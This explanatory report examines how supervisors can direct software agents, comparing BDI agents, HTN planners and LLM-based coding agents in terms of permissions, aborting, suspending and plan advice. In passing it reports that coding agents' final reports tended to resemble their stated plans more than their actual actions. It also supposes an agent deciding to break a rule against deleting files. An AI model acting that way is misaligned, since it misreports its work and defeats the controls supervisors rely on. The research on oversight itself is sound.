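# Directing AI agents that have no explicit plan: BDI, HTN and LLM agents compared

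## What does it take to direct an agent?

A software agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, at least some of which it chooses itself. It may dispatch simulated trucks around a disaster area, book travel, or edit another program's source code. Usually a person, the supervisor, remains answerable for the result and will sometimes want the agent to take another route, work in another order, or pause before doing anything irreversible. How easily the supervisor can make such changes depends on how the agent chooses its next action. In much of the older research, agents stored their goals and plans in memory as records that a person could read and change. The agents that spread in the 2020s run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. These agents choose each action based on the text they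 receive as input, with or without a plan.

Directability is the degree to which a supervisor can change what an agent does, and how, during a task. The idea comes from research on how people work with automation. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to the habit of blaming "human error" when people and machines fail together. They argued that many such systems work only because the people make up for machines that neither communicate nor cooperate. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means people can see what the automation is doing and will do next. Directability means they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in.

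In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), who worked on robots, added predictability, meaning that an agent's actions should be regular enough for others to rely on when deciding their own. They also defined directability broadly, to include commands, suggestions, and even warnings that the speaker expects to change what the other party does. In their view, a designer should aim for enough of each property to support the ways person and machine depend on each other, and more is not always better.

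Johnson and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Terrence Fong, whose robot could ask its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time. The operator could step in on perception or decision-making because Fong had modelled them as separate parts of the robot. Johnson and colleagues point out that if he had treated the robot as a black box, there would have been no way to vary the interaction with either part.

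### Three kinds of agent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve, and which plans it has adopted, called its intentions. These plans come from a library that programmers wrote in advance. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) attributes the model's longevity partly to commitment, meaning that the agent reconsiders an intention when relevant conditions change instead of replanning at every disturbance. A supervisor who looks at an intention can therefore expect the agent to still hold it a moment later, unless those conditions have changed.

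A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts with a task too large to execute and uses stored methods to break it into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. For example, "Deliver supplies to the clinic" might have one method for trucks and another for helicopters, and the truck method might yield loading, driving and unloading. The planner finishes the plan before the agent acts. Once a program executes the plan, it is an explicit plan, meaning a stored structure of goals and steps that the agent's control program reads to decide what to do next. A BDI agent's intentions are also explicit plans.

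An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the history so far, writes an action, receives the result and repeats. The software around the model, called the scaffold, builds the prompts, runs the tools and controls the loop. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) attributes the agent's behaviour to that loop rather than to any single run of the model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines an agent as a mapping from the history of its interaction with an environment to its next call. This definition doesn't require a plan. The model may still produce a written plan, which is text in the agent's context that nothing forces the agent to follow. It may also write out reasoning before it acts, in what researchers call a scratchpad.

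### Seven things a supervisor may want to do

The seven operations and three conditions below are this report's own criteria, not an established taxonomy. In the examples, a supervisor directs relief vehicles after a hurricane. Myers and Morley (2001) used that setting in *Directing Agent Communities* to try out TRAC, their framework for directing BDI agents, and several of the example orders are adapted from theirs.

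1. Require permission for a class of actions: "Ask me before you give up on any high-priority survey."
2. Choose between methods: "Try the aid organisations for information before you send a truck."
3. Fix a parameter: "Put the staging base at the airfield."
4. Add, remove or reorder steps: "Check the bridge before the road, and skip the school."
5. Pause and resume: "Leave the survey, help with the evacuation, then carry on where you stopped."
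6. Abort with clean-up: "Drop the delivery, unload the truck and tell the clinic."
7. Ask what comes next and why: "Where is truck 4 going after the clinic, and what for?"

Some of these orders are guidance, meaning standing rules or preferences that apply to a class of the agent's future decisions. The permission rule has to hold for surveys that nobody has requested yet, and the agent must recognise a case of "giving up" before it gives up. Guidance can also affect plans that don't refer to it. In Myers and Morley's example, a rule to keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations changes which plans the agent can use, even if no plan in its library mentions a reserve.

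Naming a class of actions that need approval can greatly reduce how often a supervisor is interrupted. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, most of them in Anthropic's Claude Code. Of 355,942 actions, 1,148 (about one in 310) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a directory and its contents or overwriting a shared version of the code. A supervisor who approved every action would face a median of 59 requests per session. One who approved only irreversible actions would have been interrupted about once in five sessions on average, provided that the software recognised those actions correctly.

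Aborting with clean-up requires a record of what the agent has begun and what it has promised. An operator can stop any program by cutting its power, whatever is going on inside it, but that may leave the truck half loaded and the clinic waiting. To resume, the agent needs to know where it stopped and whether the road it was about to take is still open.

### What makes a plan a handle

A plan helps with these operations only if the supervisor can name its parts. A supervisor can tell an agent to "skip the school" only if the plan lists the school visit as a separate item. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of attempts to combine the two technologies, found that some systems hold intentions as plain text and others hold them inside the language model's representations. It concluded that machine-learned intentions remain mostly implicit and lack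 transparency. An intention inside the network may well affect what the agent does, but the supervisor has no label for referring to it.

The control program must also follow the plan. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* lets a generative model propose beliefs and draft plans, but leaves the surrounding architecture to adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. An enforced plan is one held by software outside the model, which decides which step to ask the model for next. Without something like this, a numbered list of steps can fully meet the first condition and still not direct the agent.

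The plan also has to stay up to date, which is hard when an agent writes several. In 535 of the coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found both a structured task list and plans in ordinary prose. The two agreed poorly, with a mean score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The task list typically came early and divided the work the way the user's request did. The prose plans came later, after the agent had read some code, and covered the next few steps. A supervisor who removes an item from the list may therefore be correcting a plan the agent no longer follows.

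When an agent's plan is only text, whether the agent follows it depends on the model, and researchers ask whether the text is faithful. A written plan or scratchpad is faithful if it shows what determines the action, so that changing the text changes the action accordingly. A plausible plan is not evidence of faithfulness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that a persuasive rationale need not reflect the computation behind an answer.

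An agent's actions can match its written plan even if the plan did not direct them. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will run the tests and then save its changes, and does so. The written plan may have led it to act this way, or training may have given it a habit of testing first, which produced both the plan and the behaviour. The log would look the same in either case. To tell the cases apart, someone has to swap the two steps in the written plan and see which one the agent does first.

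### Programs or resources?

An older dispute about what plans do lies behind the three conditions. Looking back in *AI Magazine*, Chapman wrote that until quite recently artificial intelligence researchers had taken for granted that activity comes from making and executing plans. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) called this the plan-as-program view. In this view, a planner does the thinking and writes out a sequence of basic actions. A simple executive then performs them in order without rearranging or reinterpreting them, checks the conditions the planner specified, and returns control to the planner when it runs into trouble.

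They had four complaints about such plans. Constructing them is computationally intractable in general. The world changes in ways the planner did not foresee. An executive with no judgment of its own needs every detail written down. And somebody has to connect the symbols in the plan to things in the world, which is easy if every object carries a bar code but much harder for suitcases at an airport. They were also dissatisfied with building plans from a library of smaller plans, the idea closest to HTN planning, because each subplan has to work in all circumstances and the executive still cannot depart from the plan except by giving up.

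Their alternative was plan-as-communication, in which an agent continually decides what to do and uses a plan as one resource among several. Agre gave three people who did not know his part of Boston a single sentence of directions to the subway, about three blocks away. All three got there, although the directions omitted a fence they had to walk around and named a street that had no sign at that corner.

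Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, had reached a similar position through anthropology. She opens by contrasting two navigators. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it, and when something unexpected happens he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by wind, waves and stars. He can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman held that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. A plan is like a map, which is useful because the traveller can also look at the terrain, and accounts given afterwards make the journey seem more planned than it was.

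Agre and Chapman built Pengi to show that purposeful activity does not require plans. The program played a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Suppose a planner would produce four steps, the last of them a kick. The executive carrying out that plan kicks because its step counter has reached four, whereas Pengi kicks because it detects that the cube will probably hit the bee. The two may behave identically, but a supervisor could look up the next step only in the executive's plan, since Pengi has no plan.

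Matthew Ginsberg attacked "universal plans", which store a response for every situation, arguing that their size grows exponentially, and he extended the criticism to Pengi. A supervisor has a separate reason to be wary, because without a stored sequence, changing the order of two steps could mean changing the responses to many situations. Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* defended symbolic systems more generally, arguing that tasks calling for situated action still need symbol systems, but ones with special characteristics.

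Part of the dispute can now be measured, because LLM agents write plans, act, and then write reports. In the 2,646 coding sessions with a recoverable plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 27.7% of stated steps on average. How far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed its code. The researchers take this as support for Suchman, and it does suggest that departures were ordinary and mostly harmless. The percentage could be too low, because they sorted all activity into six broad types, so a planned test run could count as done if the agent ran some other command. It could also be too high, because the model that extracted the plans, Claude Haiku 4.5, listed some steps that were not in the text. This was true of 33 of the 171 steps the researchers checked by hand.

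They also found that the more an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than the log, much as Suchman would have predicted. Some of this effect comes from the way they measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, but it has more room to do so as the plan and log diverge. The finding may hold under a better measure, but the correlation they report (0.55) probably overstates it.

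If a plan is a program, a supervisor can steer the agent by editing it, and the behaviour changes exactly as the edit specifies. A permission check is another line that the executive will reach. But the edit has to be complete, because the executive will not fill a gap or detect that a new step is silly. If a plan is a resource, a few words are enough and the agent can handle situations nobody foresaw, but the supervisor cannot be sure in advance how the agent will act on them.

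Agre and Chapman studied recordings of people playing arcade games together. One player would shout "Turn left!" and the other would first turn right to shoot a monster, yet both would regard the instruction as carried out. Another player said not to go below a certain line, but everyone eventually did, without anyone lifting the ban, because they all understood that it was time. These instructions worked because the players were skilled and were watching the same screen. A developer who gives a coding agent a task and leaves it to work alone shares much less with it.

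LLM agents use plans as resources almost literally. Agre and Chapman supposed that if the game got harder, Pengi might need a plan to refer to, and that the plan might be in natural language. A supervisor who says "try the aid organisations first" probably wants an agent that interprets its orders. But if the order is not to delete files without permission, an agent that decides to break it, however sensibly, defeats the purpose of the rule.

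## How does a supervisor direct a BDI agent?

Enforcing an order not to delete files without permission requires a way to stop the agent after it chooses to delete a file but before it does so. In a BDI agent, this can be done by the interpreter, the program that picks plans from the library and carries them out. The interpreter repeats the same steps in the same order, so a programmer can add a check at a fixed point in the cycle, and a supervisor can change the check's rules while the agent is working.

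### One turn of the cycle

Rao and Georgeff set out the cycle in *BDI Agents* in 1995, in a simplified version of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first working BDI systems. TIGER, the prototype in which Myers and Morley tried out TRAC, also runs on PRS. It gives each simulated truck or helicopter its own agent, and a coordinator agent hands out the tasks. Suppose a truck is surveying a town when the coordinator passes it a medical emergency. The truck's interpreter then does the following:

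1. It reads a queue of events, which are new goals or changes in the agent's beliefs. The emergency arrives as a new goal.
2. It searches the library for plans that apply. Each plan has a cue, which is the kind of event that triggers it, and preconditions, which must hold according to the agent's current beliefs.
3. It selects from the applicable plans and adds its choice to the agent's intentions.
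4. It carries out a limited number of steps from each intention. A step is either an action or a subgoal, and a subgoal sends the interpreter back to the library for another plan.
5. It collects any events that have happened in the meantime, and drops goals that the agent has achieved or now believes to be impossible.

Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, give three simplified plans for a truck that receives a new task. Immediate-Response starts the task at once and applies only if the truck is free. Delay-Response puts the task on a waiting list and applies only if the truck is busy. Ignore-Response records that the agent will not do the task, and it always applies. The truck in the example is busy, so after step 2 it can either delay or ignore the emergency. The cycle doesn't determine which is better, so the choice can depend on the supervisor's preferences.

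The interpreter stores each intention as a stack, with the plan for a subgoal on top of the plan that called for it. If the supervisor asks where truck 4 is going after the clinic, the next step in the plan gives the answer, and the goal beneath it explains why. Answers about later steps are less specific because the interpreter picks a plan for a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. Rao and Georgeff recommended storing beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data structures partly because this helps when the system has to communicate with people, though they did not think a BDI system had to store them that way.

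The designer chooses how firmly a BDI agent holds on to its intentions. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a blindly committed agent sticks to its intentions and rejects any new belief or desire that clashes with them. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops a commitment if they call for it. An open-minded agent also drops commitments when its desires change. Their example of single-mindedness comes from OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. The agent that scheduled landings kept to its sequence until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still land on time, it didn't recalculate. Firm commitment makes an agent easier to predict, but a supervisor can then stop a plan by taking away the desire behind it only if the agent is open-minded.

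A supervisor can also direct a BDI agent, more slowly, by editing its plan library between runs. In an air-combat simulation, plans replaced a set of FORTRAN rules that modelled how pilots reason, and the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. Rao and Georgeff give only these two figures and don't explain how they were measured. The people who saved time were also preparing the simulation, not steering an agent during a task.

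### Three decisions a supervisor can influence

Myers and Morley reduce the agent's choices to three: whether to respond to a new goal or event, which applicable plan to use, and what values to give the plan's variables, such as the location of a staging base. By default, a TRAC agent makes all three choices without asking anyone. The supervisor then restricts the agent by adding three kinds of rules.

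A permission requirement makes the agent get approval before it carries out a certain class of actions. A consultation requirement gives the decision to the supervisor. For example, the agent might have to consult the supervisor on how to respond when a survey fails, or on where to put a staging base. A strategy preference influences the decision but leaves the agent to make it. For example, the supervisor might prefer that the agent use helicopters for surveys only in sectors that trucks probably won't reach for more than a week.

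The supervisor also needs a way to refer to kinds of plan. In TRAC, each plan has features and roles, a vocabulary similar to one Myers designed earlier for advising hierarchical planners. A feature is an attribute that distinguishes a plan from others that could do the same job. For example, one route-finding plan might have the features Optimal and Slow, and another Heuristic and Fast. A role is the part an object plays in a plan. If a route-finding plan has two variables for locations, the roles Start and Destination identify which is which. A rule can combine features a plan must have, features it must not have, and conditions on its roles. The supervisor can therefore refer to a class of plans without knowing their names.

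TRAC also lets the supervisor adjust which events trigger a report from the agents, how often reports arrive and how much detail they contain. Early in an operation, the supervisor may want full reports at regular intervals. Summaries may be enough in a crisis, because by then the supervisor knows the situation.

A supervisor's preferences do not change the steps inside a plan. If the only plan for surveying a district visits the bridge, the road and the school in that order, no preference will make the truck check the road first or leave out the school. The supervisor would have to either get a programmer to write another plan or assign the three visits as separate tasks.

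### Asking before abandoning a survey

Myers and Morley use this vocabulary to write a rule that requires an agent to get permission before it abandons a survey requested by the operations manager. The first half of the rule describes the agent's situation by its beliefs, goal and current intentions, and the second half describes the actions that need permission.

Suppose truck 4 is surveying a coastal town for the operations manager when a medical emergency comes in. Its library contains plans to abandon the survey and take the emergency, to postpone the survey and take the emergency, and to ignore the emergency. The table compares the rule with the truck's situation if the interpreter selects the first plan.

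| Part of the rule | What the rule requires | Truck 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Nothing | Matches whatever the truck believes |
| Goal | A survey for the operations manager, at any location and with any priority | Matches: the survey of the coastal town |
| Intentions | Nothing | Matches whatever else the truck is doing |
| Feature of the selected plan | Abandon | Matches: the plan has this feature |
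| Type of the current task | Survey | Matches |

The interpreter finds and ranks the applicable plans as usual, then checks the top plan against the permission requirements before starting it. Here the plan matches a requirement, so the interpreter asks the supervisor for permission. If the supervisor agrees, the truck abandons the survey. If the supervisor refuses, the interpreter moves down the ranking until it finds a plan it may use or runs out of plans. The next plan might be to postpone the survey, which doesn't have the feature Abandon, so the truck can go ahead without asking.

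A refusal removes one option without choosing another. The supervisor may have refused because the survey matters, and might be willing to let the truck finish it later. But if ignoring the emergency ranks second, the truck will ignore it. To get a particular alternative, the supervisor has to add a strategy preference.

The supervisor could use the two empty slots to narrow the rule, for example so that it applies only when the agent believes it is in radio contact, or only while the agent is carrying out a certain class of plan. TRAC agents are free to act unless a rule applies, so the radio condition would let a truck that had lost contact abandon the survey without permission. That may be sensible in a hurricane, but a similar condition would be a poor way to protect files. To limit the rule to high-priority surveys, the supervisor would need to add one more condition on the priority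 of the current task.

The check also relies on programmers to label plans correctly. If someone writes a plan that gives up a survey halfway and forgets the feature Abandon, the interpreter will run it without prompting the supervisor. The rule will immediately cover any correctly labelled plan that someone adds later, without the supervisor having to do anything.

### When the supervisor's rules conflict

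Strategy preferences can contradict one another, but permission requirements can't; at worst, they make the agent ask for permission more often. The first version of TIGER handled only direct conflicts between preferences, where one rule recommends a plan and another advises against it, and settled them by a fixed order of precedence among the rules.

In their 2002 paper, Myers and Morley gave each preference a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the preferences it satisfies, minus the total weight of those it violates. Suppose one preference, with a weight of 5, is to adopt medical emergencies that involve more than five people, and another, with a weight of 3, is to choose no plan that delays a medical task. If an emergency involves eight people and the truck is busy, putting the emergency on the waiting list satisfies the first preference and violates the second, so it scores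 5 − 3 = 2. Ignoring the emergency violates the first but satisfies the second, because a plan that ignores a task doesn't, strictly speaking, delay it, so it scores 3 − 5 = −2.

The supervisor presumably wants the truck to leave its survey and help at once. But Immediate-Response doesn't apply to a busy truck, so the interpreter never scores it. Myers and Morley call this a situated conflict, because something the agent is already doing blocks the plan that the guidance recommends. They solve it by building a new plan on the spot that first frees the truck, by pausing or ending its current task, and then responds to the emergency. In this example the combined plan would satisfy both rules and score 8. TIGER considers such a plan only if the current task isn't nearly finished, the new task has at least as high a priority, and some current preference recommends the combination.

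A weighted preference against a plan lowers its score but doesn't rule it out, because enough preferences in the plan's favor can outweigh it. If the supervisor wants to be certain of making the final decision, a permission requirement is safer, because the interpreter checks it after ranking the plans.

The weights also do nothing about indirect conflicts, in which two rules recommend plans that are compatible when chosen but interfere with each other later, for example because each ends up waiting for the other. Myers and Morley leave this as an open research question because the interference is hard to detect in advance. The problem affects any agent that does several things at once, with or without guidance, but a supervisor who adds rules one at a time could easily create such a conflict and get no warning.

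### Calling off a task

A truck may need to take extra steps before it can drop its current task. Myers and Morley give the example of a truck that has already picked up supplies for an emergency. Before stopping, it should at least take the supplies to a local depot so that another agent can deliver them. Myers and Morley wrote TIGER's clean-up plans by hand, which was manageable because each task had fewer than five subtasks.

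Morley later helped to develop a general method, which Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007) presented in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, then combined it with a method for suspending and resuming. Their running example is Alice, who is writing a paper for a conference with the help of a software assistant. The assistant is modelled on CALO, the research project from which Apple's Siri evolved. Its goal is to support the submission, and its plan for doing so has five parts:

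1. Get a paper number for the company's records.
2. Keep track of Alice's progress on the abstract.
3. Obtain clearance to publish.
4. Keep track of her progress on the paper, in parallel with part 3.
5. Follow the company's procedure for submitting the paper.

To get clearance, the assistant uses another plan, which sends a request to Alice's manager, waits for a reply and checks that the reply is positive. While the assistant is waiting, Alice finds out that she can't attend the conference and tells the assistant to abort the submission.

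The assistant could drop the goal, meaning that it stops work and does nothing more. The manager would then still be considering a request that nobody needed, and the company's records would contain a number for a paper that didn't exist. Aborting the goal means cleaning up as well as stopping. Each plan can have an abort method, which is code that the agent runs if it has to abort the plan. Harland and colleagues treat dropping as a special case of aborting, with no clean-up.

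Alice's command starts at the top, with the submission goal, and works down to whatever is running at the bottom. The clean-up then goes back up:

1. The assistant runs the abort method of the clearance plan, which tells the manager that Alice no longer needs clearance.
2. It ends the plan for tracking the paper, which needs no special clean-up.
3. It drops the two goals that these plans served.
4. It runs the abort method of the submission plan, which tells the registry that the paper number is obsolete.
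5. It drops the submission goal.

The order matters because the lower plans run inside the higher ones. If the assistant dropped the submission plan too early, it would also drop the message to the manager before sending it. Harland and colleagues therefore give a condition that must hold before the agent runs the abort method of a task *v*:

AC(*v*) ≡ to_abort(*v*) ∧ ¬∃*v′* (*v* = parent(*v′*) ∧ active(*v′*))

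The first part is true if the agent has to abort *v* or any task above it. The second part is true if *v* has no active subtasks left.

The agent also has to stop its normal work as soon as the command arrives. Harland and colleagues do this by automatically rewriting the agent's program so that every step first waits for a condition called ready(*v*). This condition becomes false once the agent has to abort or suspend *v* or a task above it, and the interpreter then cannot start the next step, wherever it is in the plan. But a single action always runs to the end once started, so the command comes too late if the supervisor wanted to prevent an action that has already begun.

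Thangarajah and colleagues' abort methods are meant to leave things in a stable state and recover resources where possible, rather than reverse everything the agent has done. They point out that reversing an action can do harm, and may not be possible at all. For example, the manager has already read the request, and the assistant can't undo that.

Aborting also differs from failing. A plan fails when the agent can't carry out one of its steps. The failure passes upwards, and since Alice still wants the result, the agent may well try again. An abort comes from above and removes the reason for trying, even if the agent could have succeeded.

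It is especially important for a supervisor to distinguish aborting a plan from aborting a goal, because an agent that keeps its goal may try another plan. Suppose Alice gets a promotion while her request is waiting, and employees at her new level have clearance automatically. The assistant aborts the clearance plan and cancels the request, but it keeps the goal of obtaining clearance, so it picks another plan, which is to register a form. If Alice had aborted the goal, the assistant would not have looked for another plan. In the hurricane, if a supervisor aborts only the plan to deliver supplies by truck, the supplies may go by helicopter instead, so the supervisor has to abort the goal to stop the delivery.

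### Putting a task on hold

Alice may only want to pause work on the paper. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) lists several reasons for suspending a task, such as two tasks that need the same money, a plan that depends on someone who is on holiday, or a request from the user. In every case the agent goes through the task twice. It first pauses everything below the suspended goal, so that no step keeps running while the agent is still working out what to do. Then it starts again from the top and suspends each goal and plan properly.

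The agent suspends tasks from the top down, the reverse of the order for clean-up after an abort, because a plan's suspend method can determine what happens to the tasks below it. The method may let a short task finish, abort one that would be easy to redo, or release something that others need. In Alice's company, only work in progress may hold a clearance, so when she suspends the submission, the assistant cancels her request to the manager and has to send it again when she resumes the submission.

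A suspended plan may no longer make sense when the agent resumes it. A plan can have preconditions, which matter only when the interpreter selects it, and in-conditions, which must hold for as long as it runs. By default, the agent checks the in-conditions when it resumes the plan, and if they are false, it aborts the plan and looks for another. Thangarajah and colleagues give an example in which this default fails. An assistant is entering Alice's details on a website to register her for a conference when she suspends her travel arrangements. By the time she resumes them, the web session has expired, so the assistant aborts the plan. The library has no other plan for entering her details, so the goal fails. The assistant can log in again, as a person would, only if the programmer anticipated an expired session and wrote a resume method for it.

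An agent also doesn't have to resume a suspended task automatically. Thangarajah and colleagues propose attaching a condition to each suspended task, such as the arrival of more money. When the condition becomes true, the agent reconsiders the task and may resume it, leave it suspended or abort it. This helps a supervisor only partly, because the money's arrival prompts the agent to reconsider the task but doesn't guarantee that it will resume it. Neither the 2008 paper nor the later one by Harland and colleagues includes these conditions in its formal rules, so under those rules a task stays suspended until there is an explicit signal to resume it.

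### How far the designs have been tested

Harland and colleagues built a prototype in about 1,100 lines of the programming language Prolog. They ran it on Alice's submission without interruptions and on five variations in which she or the assistant aborts, suspends or resumes something. They offer no proofs that the method always behaves as intended, and their printed record of the suspended submission doesn't quite match their design. When the submission is suspended, the assistant cancels the paper number, although the submission plan has no suspend method for doing so. When the submission resumes, the assistant doesn't resend the clearance request it had withdrawn, but the manager approves that request anyway. The run still completes without an error because the researchers supplied the approval as an input. These look like slips in the example rather than flaws in the method, but they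 show how easily a clean-up mistake can go unnoticed.

The method also assumes that clean-up never fails. If it does fail, for instance because the company's registry is offline, the agent stops running the clean-up method and does nothing further about it. Harland and colleagues call the assumption pragmatic, since otherwise an agent might need to clean up after its clean-up without end. The supervisor therefore can't take a completed abort as a guarantee that the number is cancelled or the truck unloaded, and someone still has to check.

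The method covers goals that the agent can finish achieving, but not goals to keep something true, such as having two helicopters in reserve. The combined version also lacks a feature of Thangarajah and colleagues' 2007 scheme. If Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results and gives up writing, the 2007 scheme aborts the parallel request for clearance, because the submission can no longer succeed. Harland and colleagues list this feature as future work.

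In 2015, Harland and colleagues compared six platforms for building BDI agents. Only one, SPARK, ran an abort method for a plan. Jason and Jadex could both suspend and resume goals, but when told to abort a goal, they simply dropped it. In Jason, a programmer who wanted any clean-up had to write it and call it by hand. None of the six had methods to run when a goal was suspended or resumed.

None of these papers tests whether supervisors do better with these controls. Myers and Morley say that TIGER already demonstrates their value, but they report no experiment in which people directed the agents with and without guidance. The papers on aborting and suspending don't study users. They show that researchers could specify these controls precisely and build working prototypes, but not that a supervisor in a hurry will write the right rule or remember whether to abort the plan or the goal.

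### What the library leaves out

A TRAC agent can only do what its library allows, however well the supervisor uses these controls. Myers and Morley assume that the library already covers everything the agent needs for its tasks, and guidance ranks the alternatives in it. They see the appeal of letting a supervisor define new behaviour while the agent is running, but warn that this would need careful control because someone could create an incorrect or dangerous capability. The plans that TIGER builds to free a busy truck are a cautious step in that direction, since they only combine pieces that programmers have already written.

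Xu, Lumley and colleagues observe in *A Practical Operational Semantics for Classical Planning in BDI Agents* that most practical BDI systems still rely on a plan library written in advance. They argue that this puts a heavy burden on programmers and that the agent can still struggle when its surroundings change. They propose letting the agent construct plans as it runs, and some recent systems have a language model draft them. The supervisor may then have to direct an agent whose next plan nobody has seen or labelled with features such as Abandon.

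## How does a person steer an HTN planner?

An HTN planner also works from a library, but it builds the whole plan before the agent takes its first step. A supervisor can set restrictions before planning starts, then read the finished plan and ask for changes before the agent acts on it. Checking whether a changed plan is still acceptable can be surprisingly hard.

### Tasks, methods and operators

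Nau, Au and colleagues (2003), in *SHOP2*, describe a planner that received one of the top four awards at the 2002 International Planning Competition. It represents the state of the world as a set of facts, such as "truck 4 is at the depot", and it needs three kinds of description:

- **Tasks** are activities to carry out. The agent can execute a primitive task directly, but the planner has to break down a compound task.
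- **Operators** describe primitive tasks. Each has preconditions, a list of facts that the action deletes (*del*) and a list that it adds (*add*). In state *s*, the action produces the state *s′* = (*s* − *del*) ∪ *add*.
- **Methods** describe ways to break down compound tasks. Each names a task, the preconditions for using the method, and the subtasks, with any constraints on their order.

The planner receives an initial state and some tasks to accomplish. In simplified form, it then does the following:

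1. If no tasks remain, return the plan.
2. Pick a task that doesn't have to wait for any other remaining task.
3. If the task is primitive, find an operator for it whose preconditions hold. Add the action to the end of the plan, update the state and remove the task.
4. If the task is compound, find the methods for it whose preconditions hold. Choose one, replace the task with the method's subtasks, and work on one of those next.
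5. If nothing applies in step 3 or 4, go back to an earlier choice and try another option. Otherwise, return to step 1.

SHOP2 adds actions in the order in which the agent will execute them, so it can track the expected state at each step. Nau and colleagues report a proof that, for a large class of problems, SHOP2 will find a correct plan if its methods and operators can produce one. A classical planner receives a goal, a set of facts that should be true at the end, and may use any executable sequence of actions that achieves it. An HTN plan must be executable and must also come from the methods.

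### One trip, two methods

A small example in Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* has one compound task, travel(*x*, *y*), and two methods for it:

- **taxi-travel:** get a taxi, ride from *x* to *y*, pay the driver.
- **air-travel:** buy a ticket, travel from *x* to the nearest airport, fly to the airport nearest *y*, travel from there to *y*.

Suppose a researcher has to get from an office in Baltimore to a hotel in Philadelphia, about 90 miles away. Taxi-travel applies if she can afford the fare, and air-travel applies if the two places have different nearest airports. Both apply here, and the planner happens to try air-travel first. That leaves two smaller travel tasks, from the office to the Baltimore airport and from the Philadelphia airport to the hotel. Only taxi-travel applies to these, since each starts and ends near the same airport. If buying a ticket counts as one action,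 the finished plan has eight actions: buying the ticket, three for the first taxi, the flight, and three for the second taxi.

Now the supervisor adds a rule against flying between cities less than 200 miles apart, an example from *Domain Metatheories* (Myers 2000). When the planner reaches step 4 for the main travel task, it can no longer choose air-travel, so it skips that whole branch of the search, including flights and ways to reach the airport. Taxi-travel is the only method left, and the plan has three actions.

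If the researcher can't afford a 90-mile taxi ride, the planner finds no plan. Most people would take the train, but the planner's library has no method for train travel, and a rule about which methods to use can't add one.

### Advice before planning

Myers calls such rules advice, and her *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (1996) introduced a planner that accepts it. The planner recognises a flight by the same kind of features and roles that TRAC later used for BDI agents, so a programmer would have to give air-travel a feature such as Air.

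Advice comes in two forms. With method advice, the supervisor tells the planner to use or avoid a kind of approach for a class of tasks, as in the rule about short flights. Role advice concerns the objects the plan uses, for example by requiring three-star hotels with ensuite rooms on any holiday in Scotland. The planner applies both kinds to every matching task at any level of the hierarchy, so the supervisor doesn't have to know in advance where a short flight might appear.

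The 1996 algorithm enforces advice strictly, so it returns no plan unless it can satisfy all the advice. The researcher who can't afford the taxi would get no plan, even though she could have flown. In *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (2000), Myers offers two alternatives. One favors choices that fit the advice but disregards advice when necessary, and the other looks for a subset of the advice that the planner can satisfy. Either would be reasonable if the supervisor only dislikes short flights, but if the supervisor meant the rule as a ban, the planner must enforce it strictly.

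People also may not know what they want until they see some options. Myers ranks features on scales such as comfort and affordability, and has the planner produce several plans from different parts of those scales, so one plan might be cheap but uncomfortable and another expensive but comfortable. The rankings change the order in which the planner tries its options but don't remove any, so a careless ranking can't make a problem unsolvable.

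PASSAT, a later system from the same institute, leaves much more of the work to the person. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues designed it for planning special operations missions, where nobody could write down all the relevant knowledge (*Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*). The user can expand a task with a template, which is much like an HTN method, list the subtasks by hand, or leave the expansion to the automated planner. The user can also sketch a few tasks at different levels of the hierarchy and have PASSAT propose complete plans that contain them. If no legal plan fits the sketch, PASSAT points out the problems and suggests repairs.

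Advice in PASSAT can apply to the whole plan, for example by limiting it to three landing zones. A planner handles this kind of rule well because the planner or the user can revise a draft that needs a fourth landing zone. A BDI agent that chooses plans as it acts may discover that it needs a fourth zone only after it has used the first three.

PASSAT treats its templates as guidelines. The user may override a constraint, drop a task or insert one that no template contains, so the researcher could add a train journey. But PASSAT then checks less of the plan, and the user has to know that the trains are running.

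### Changing a finished plan

Suppose the supervisor reads the three-step taxi plan and asks the planner to remove the last step, paying the driver. The researcher can still get a taxi and ride to the hotel, so the remaining actions are executable. A classical planner whose only goal is to have her at the hotel would accept the shorter plan, but an HTN planner would reject it because neither method produces a taxi ride without payment.

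*Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) argues that a changed plan should still be one that the planner's methods can produce. Methods often contain requirements found nowhere else in the problem description, and a planner that ignored them could accept any executable sequence of actions. The paper then analyzes how hard it is, in the worst case, to answer various requests for changes. Several of these requests came from experience with MAPGEN, which helped plan the activities of Mars rovers.

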